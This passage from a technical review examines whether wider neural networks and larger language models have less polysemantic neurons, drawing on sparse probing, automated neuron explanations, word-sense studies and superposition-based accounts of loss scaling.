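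| Neurons per layer | Neurons that can be active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | all | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | all | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | all | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making the layers 32 times wider raised the score by 0.1, and allowing only 8 neurons to be active raised it by another 0.2. Korznikov and colleagues credit the improvement to sparsity rather than width. At a fixed width, limiting activity did raise the score more than any widening they tried. But the comparison doesn't include a narrow network with the same limit, so we can't tell whether the limit would work as well without the extra neurons.

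Widening the layer also makes up for the accuracy lost by limiting how many neurons can be active. In a fit to 35 models, the loss was proportional to M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015), where M is the layer's width relative to the rest of the network and K is the number of neurons that can be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

### The cost of the extra neurons

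Widening a network takes more computing even when the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, because ordinary hardware multiplies the zeros too. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Many neurons also go dead during training, which wastes part of the added width. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect this kind of network ever to become as efficient as a dense one.

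Milder sparsity takes less compute on some Nvidia chips, which can skip zeros if exactly two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Kong and colleagues imposed this pattern on their split for CIFAR-100, with 8 neurons and α = 2. Accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 61.9% for an unrestricted random split and 53.9% for the dense network.

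## Do larger language models have less mixed neurons?

Larger language models usually have wider layers, so their neurons should be less mixed if the width prediction holds. Neuron-level studies support this only in part. Some features have a dedicated neuron only in larger models, but others show no change, and automatic explanations fit the neurons of larger models worse. Research on how a model's loss depends on its width suggests that a wide model may tolerate mixing instead of removing it.

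### What width means in a transformer

A transformer has two widths. One is the width of the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. The other is the number of neurons in each MLP, the fully connected part of a layer, which reads the residual stream, applies an activation function and adds its output back. The MLP is usually about four times as wide as the residual stream. GPT-2, for example, has a residual stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons per layer. Researchers study mixed neurons in the MLP because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

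Designers usually enlarge both widths together and add layers. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that across four families of open models, the number of parameters grows roughly as the 2.5th power of the residual stream's width. Widening alone would give an exponent of about 2, so doubling the width typically comes with about 40% more layers and 5.7 times as many parameters. A larger model probably also represents more features, so comparing model sizes doesn't isolate the effect of width.

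### Looking for single neurons in the Pythia models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues compared seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven learned from the same text, so differences in training data don't affect the comparison, but differences in both width and depth do. The smallest model has 6 layers of 2,048 neurons and the largest has 32 layers of 16,384, which is 43 times as many neurons in total.

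Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature. They tested over 100 features, such as a text's language, a word's part of speech, or a person's occupation. For each one, they reduced k from 256 to 1 and recorded the best result from any layer. They scored the probes by F1, which reaches 1 only if the probe finds every occurrence of the feature and raises no false alarms.

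On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the trend differed between kinds of feature:

- Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from few neurons as the models grew.
- Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed.
- For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Models may learn features in order of usefulness, so even the smallest model has learned parts of speech, while rarer features get their own neurons only in larger models. Larger models may also split a feature. A small model could have one neuron for words in capital letters, and a large one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons, so its score with any single neuron would fall even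 if every neuron had become more specific.

That effect makes larger models look worse, but having more neurons also makes them look better. The best match for a given feature among 524,000 neurons should be closer than the best among 12,000, even if the neurons are just as mixed. The average trend combines both effects with any real change in mixing.

The single-neuron score is also a poor guide to what else a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", and found many neurons that each identified one compound word almost perfectly and did not respond to either of its words in other pairs. In a much wider sample of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Three such neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", and the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination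 the researchers observed.

Extra width is unlikely to separate features that each represent a pair of adjacent tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and even the common ones may far outnumber the neurons in a layer. Only one pair can end at a given position, so two of these features never occur together there and sharing neurons does little harm. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of heavy superposition in roughly the first quarter of the layers in every model they studied. Neurons there combined large input weights with strongly negative biases, as an idealized construction for packing many phrases into few neurons requires. This evidence is at most suggestive, since the clean neurons were the ones with negative biases in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues.

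The clearest candidates for clean neurons were in the middle layers, where some neurons were active almost only in French text, or only in code written in Go. When Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron to zero, the loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the largest one. The larger model depends less on its French neuron, perhaps because other neurons do similar work. The difference in loss doesn't show which of the two French neurons is cleaner. Gurnee and colleagues also stress that it is hard to prove a neuron has a single meaning, because it may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

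### Automatic explanations by model size

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A second model used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. Each explanation's score is mainly the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. A mixed neuron should get a low score, since no short explanation covers several unrelated meanings.

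Most scores were low, and they fell sharply as the model being explained got larger (summarized in Atkinson and Feucht's 2024 course notes, *Automated Interpretability*). When OpenAI announced the work, it suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Scores did fall with depth, and larger models have more layers. A neuron in a late layer may have one meaning that is too abstract for a short explanation, so the decline doesn't show that larger models have more mixed neurons.

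Korznikov and colleagues kept their story models at five layers and found that widening the layers raised a similar score. The models are tiny and the scoring differs, but the result is consistent with depth, not width, causing the decline across model sizes.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the average score was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for the directions they found. Part of this gap is expected because the search optimized the directions for the score. Still, it suggests that many features in this layer don't align with individual neurons.

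The score may not reveal much about an individual neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited these explanations and added a causal test. If a neuron represents years, for example, replacing its activation with the value from another input should change how the model completes a sentence about years. Even the highest-scoring neurons often did not behave as their explanations implied.

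### Different meanings or different senses of a word?

Both studies date from 2023, and more recent counts of mixed neurons across model sizes appear to be rare. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* includes neuron-level data for nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, but Ait Hou and Hwa designed their experiments to find out how often a neuron looks polysemantic only because it responds to a word with several senses.

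They took 407 such words from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and compared a layer's neuron activations for pairs of sentences:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, two senses of one word activated more similar sets of neurons than a word and its synonym did. If neurons mainly tracked meaning, the synonyms would have activated the more similar sets. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity of the activations was 0.117 for two senses of the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

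In sentences containing words with several senses, about 57% of the input pairs that made a standard test call a neuron polysemantic shared a word. This is a share of input pairs, not of neurons, and applies only to such words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores in GPT-2, 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6 lost that label, as did 10.4% on average across layers. Most flagged neurons therefore kept the label, but Ait Hou and Hwa consider the percentages that lost it conservative lower bounds, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that most reliably detect each word.

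The size of the error also varies with the model. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated how much more a shared word adds to similarity than a shared meaning does, as a fraction of the gap between the most and least similar kinds of pair. A value of 1 means the word accounts for the whole gap.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Value in the first layer | Lowest value in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
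| GPT-2 Medium | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 13,824 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 20,480 | 0.91 | 0.29 |

Shared words matter more in the first layer of the larger models, including within the Pythia family, where the value rises from 0.84 at 1 billion parameters to 0.91 at 6.9 billion. The lowest values are about the same at every size. A standard test would therefore probably exaggerate mixing more in the early layers of a large model than in those of a small one, and averaging over all layers would combine different errors. The published correction covers only GPT-2 and needs labelled senses, so nobody can yet say whether the corrected share of mixed neurons rises or falls with size. This problem affects the compound-word neurons of Gurnee and colleagues less, because their other triggers were unrelated phrases.

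Neurons that respond to both senses of "bank" don't seem to result from a lack of room either. Ait Hou and Hwa examined sparse autoencoders with 32,000 and 128,000 features, trained on GPT-2. Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of the features active for a word did not distinguish its senses in the smaller autoencoders, compared with 22% to 33% in the larger ones. If a lack of room caused the mixing, four times as many features should have reduced it.

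In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing neurons that respond to only one sense changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as removing the same number of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. As with the French neuron, a few neurons matter less in a larger model, partly because they are a smaller share of each layer. Fifty neurons make up 1.6% of a layer in GPT-2 and 0.24% in Pythia-12B.

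### Why interference gets cheaper with width

The loss of a language model falls steadily as the model grows. Liu and colleagues propose that superposition explains part of this. Their argument starts with the overlap between two random directions of length one in m dimensions. Rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then just the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's m coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/m:

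average of (u·v)² = 1/m

Training can't do much better than chance here. Among n directions of length one, the largest squared overlap is always at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. For 50,000 tokens, each with its own direction in the residual stream, the numbers at the widths of the smallest and largest Pythia models in Gurnee and colleagues' study are:

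| | Width 512 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per dimension | 98 | 12 |
| Average squared overlap of random directions | 0.00195 | 0.00024 |
| Lower limit on the largest squared overlap | 0.00193 | 0.00022 |
| Average capacity per token, at most | 0.01 | 0.08 |

When one feature is present alone, each feature that overlaps with it adds an error roughly equal to the square of the overlap. If the number of features stays the same, the total error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the layer's width. Widening the layer from 512 to 4,096 dimensions therefore cuts the error to about an eighth, but no token comes close to having its own dimension.

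Liu and colleagues tested this in a version of the toy autoencoder with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, so features outnumbered dimensions by at least ten to one. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. The loss then depended on how often the dropped features occurred, and it fell with width as a power law only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law.

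Pushing every direction towards length one instead made the network represent all the features with overlapping directions. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, for three different distributions of feature frequency, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The loss falls faster than this when a few features are much more common than the rest. At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

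The loss can therefore keep falling with width while every feature still shares its dimensions. Giving a feature its own neuron would then bring little benefit, as in the earlier example of random directions in a wide layer. Liu and colleagues did not test this claim about neurons. Their autoencoder has no activation function on its hidden layer, so nothing in it favours the neuron axes.

### What Liu and colleagues measured in open models

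"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It treated tokens as features and analyzed the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. Each token has one row in this matrix, and no row was close to zero, so the models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, although the data were too noisy to fit a line.

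They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^α + constant

where C and α are the same for all models and the constant depends on the model family and the text. The constant is needed because some uncertainty about the next word remains at any size. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes a little under half of the part of the loss that depends on width. From published figures for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

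An exponent near 1 doesn't prove that overlap is the cause. These models get deeper as they get wider, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers, which process the text instead of just representing it, must also contribute to the loss. They assume that this contribution shrinks at a similar rate. They also cite a different toy model that predicts the same 1/m because many parameters do the same job with independent noise, which averages out. They think that model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. Shi and colleagues judge in their September 2026 survey that the empirical fit doesn't identify the mechanism behind the scaling of the loss throughout the network.

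The evidence on neurons is even more indirect, because these measurements can't show whether a wide model's MLP neurons are clean or mixed. The output head reads the residual stream, and rotating the two together would leave every overlap unchanged.

### Trading depth for width

To separate width from size, one can compare models with the same number of parameters but different shapes. Partly in response to work by Liu and colleagues, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, training small language models in 152 configurations at twelve parameter counts from 0.3 million to 50 million. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, so a wider model with the same number of parameters has fewer layers.

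They looked for what they call gradient superposition. For each pair of input coordinates, they calculated how similarly the model's output responds to small changes in the two, averaged over inputs. They combined all these values, including each coordinate paired with itself, into one number, F. At each budget of 10 million parameters or more, shapes with a lower loss also had a lower F, with a correlation of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative.

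A low F doesn't show that neurons are clean, because F also measures how strongly the output responds. Doubling all the coefficients of a linear model quadruples its F, although its inputs share the output exactly as before. A model that ignores its input has an F of zero. In one of Sun and colleagues' toy experiments, a model that always output the average of the training data did slightly better than the trained network. They say that F doesn't count features.

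Sun and colleagues found that, under their training recipe, the depth that gave the lowest loss grew roughly as the 0.46th power of the number of parameters, which leaves a power of about 0.27 for width. With ten times the parameters, the best model would be about 2.9 times as deep but only 1.9 times as wide. If that also held for larger models, the best models would gain neurons per layer slowly, while the number of features might grow much faster. Scoring individual neurons in their 152 configurations would test the width prediction better than any comparison between small and large models, but Sun and colleagues measured only the response of the whole network.
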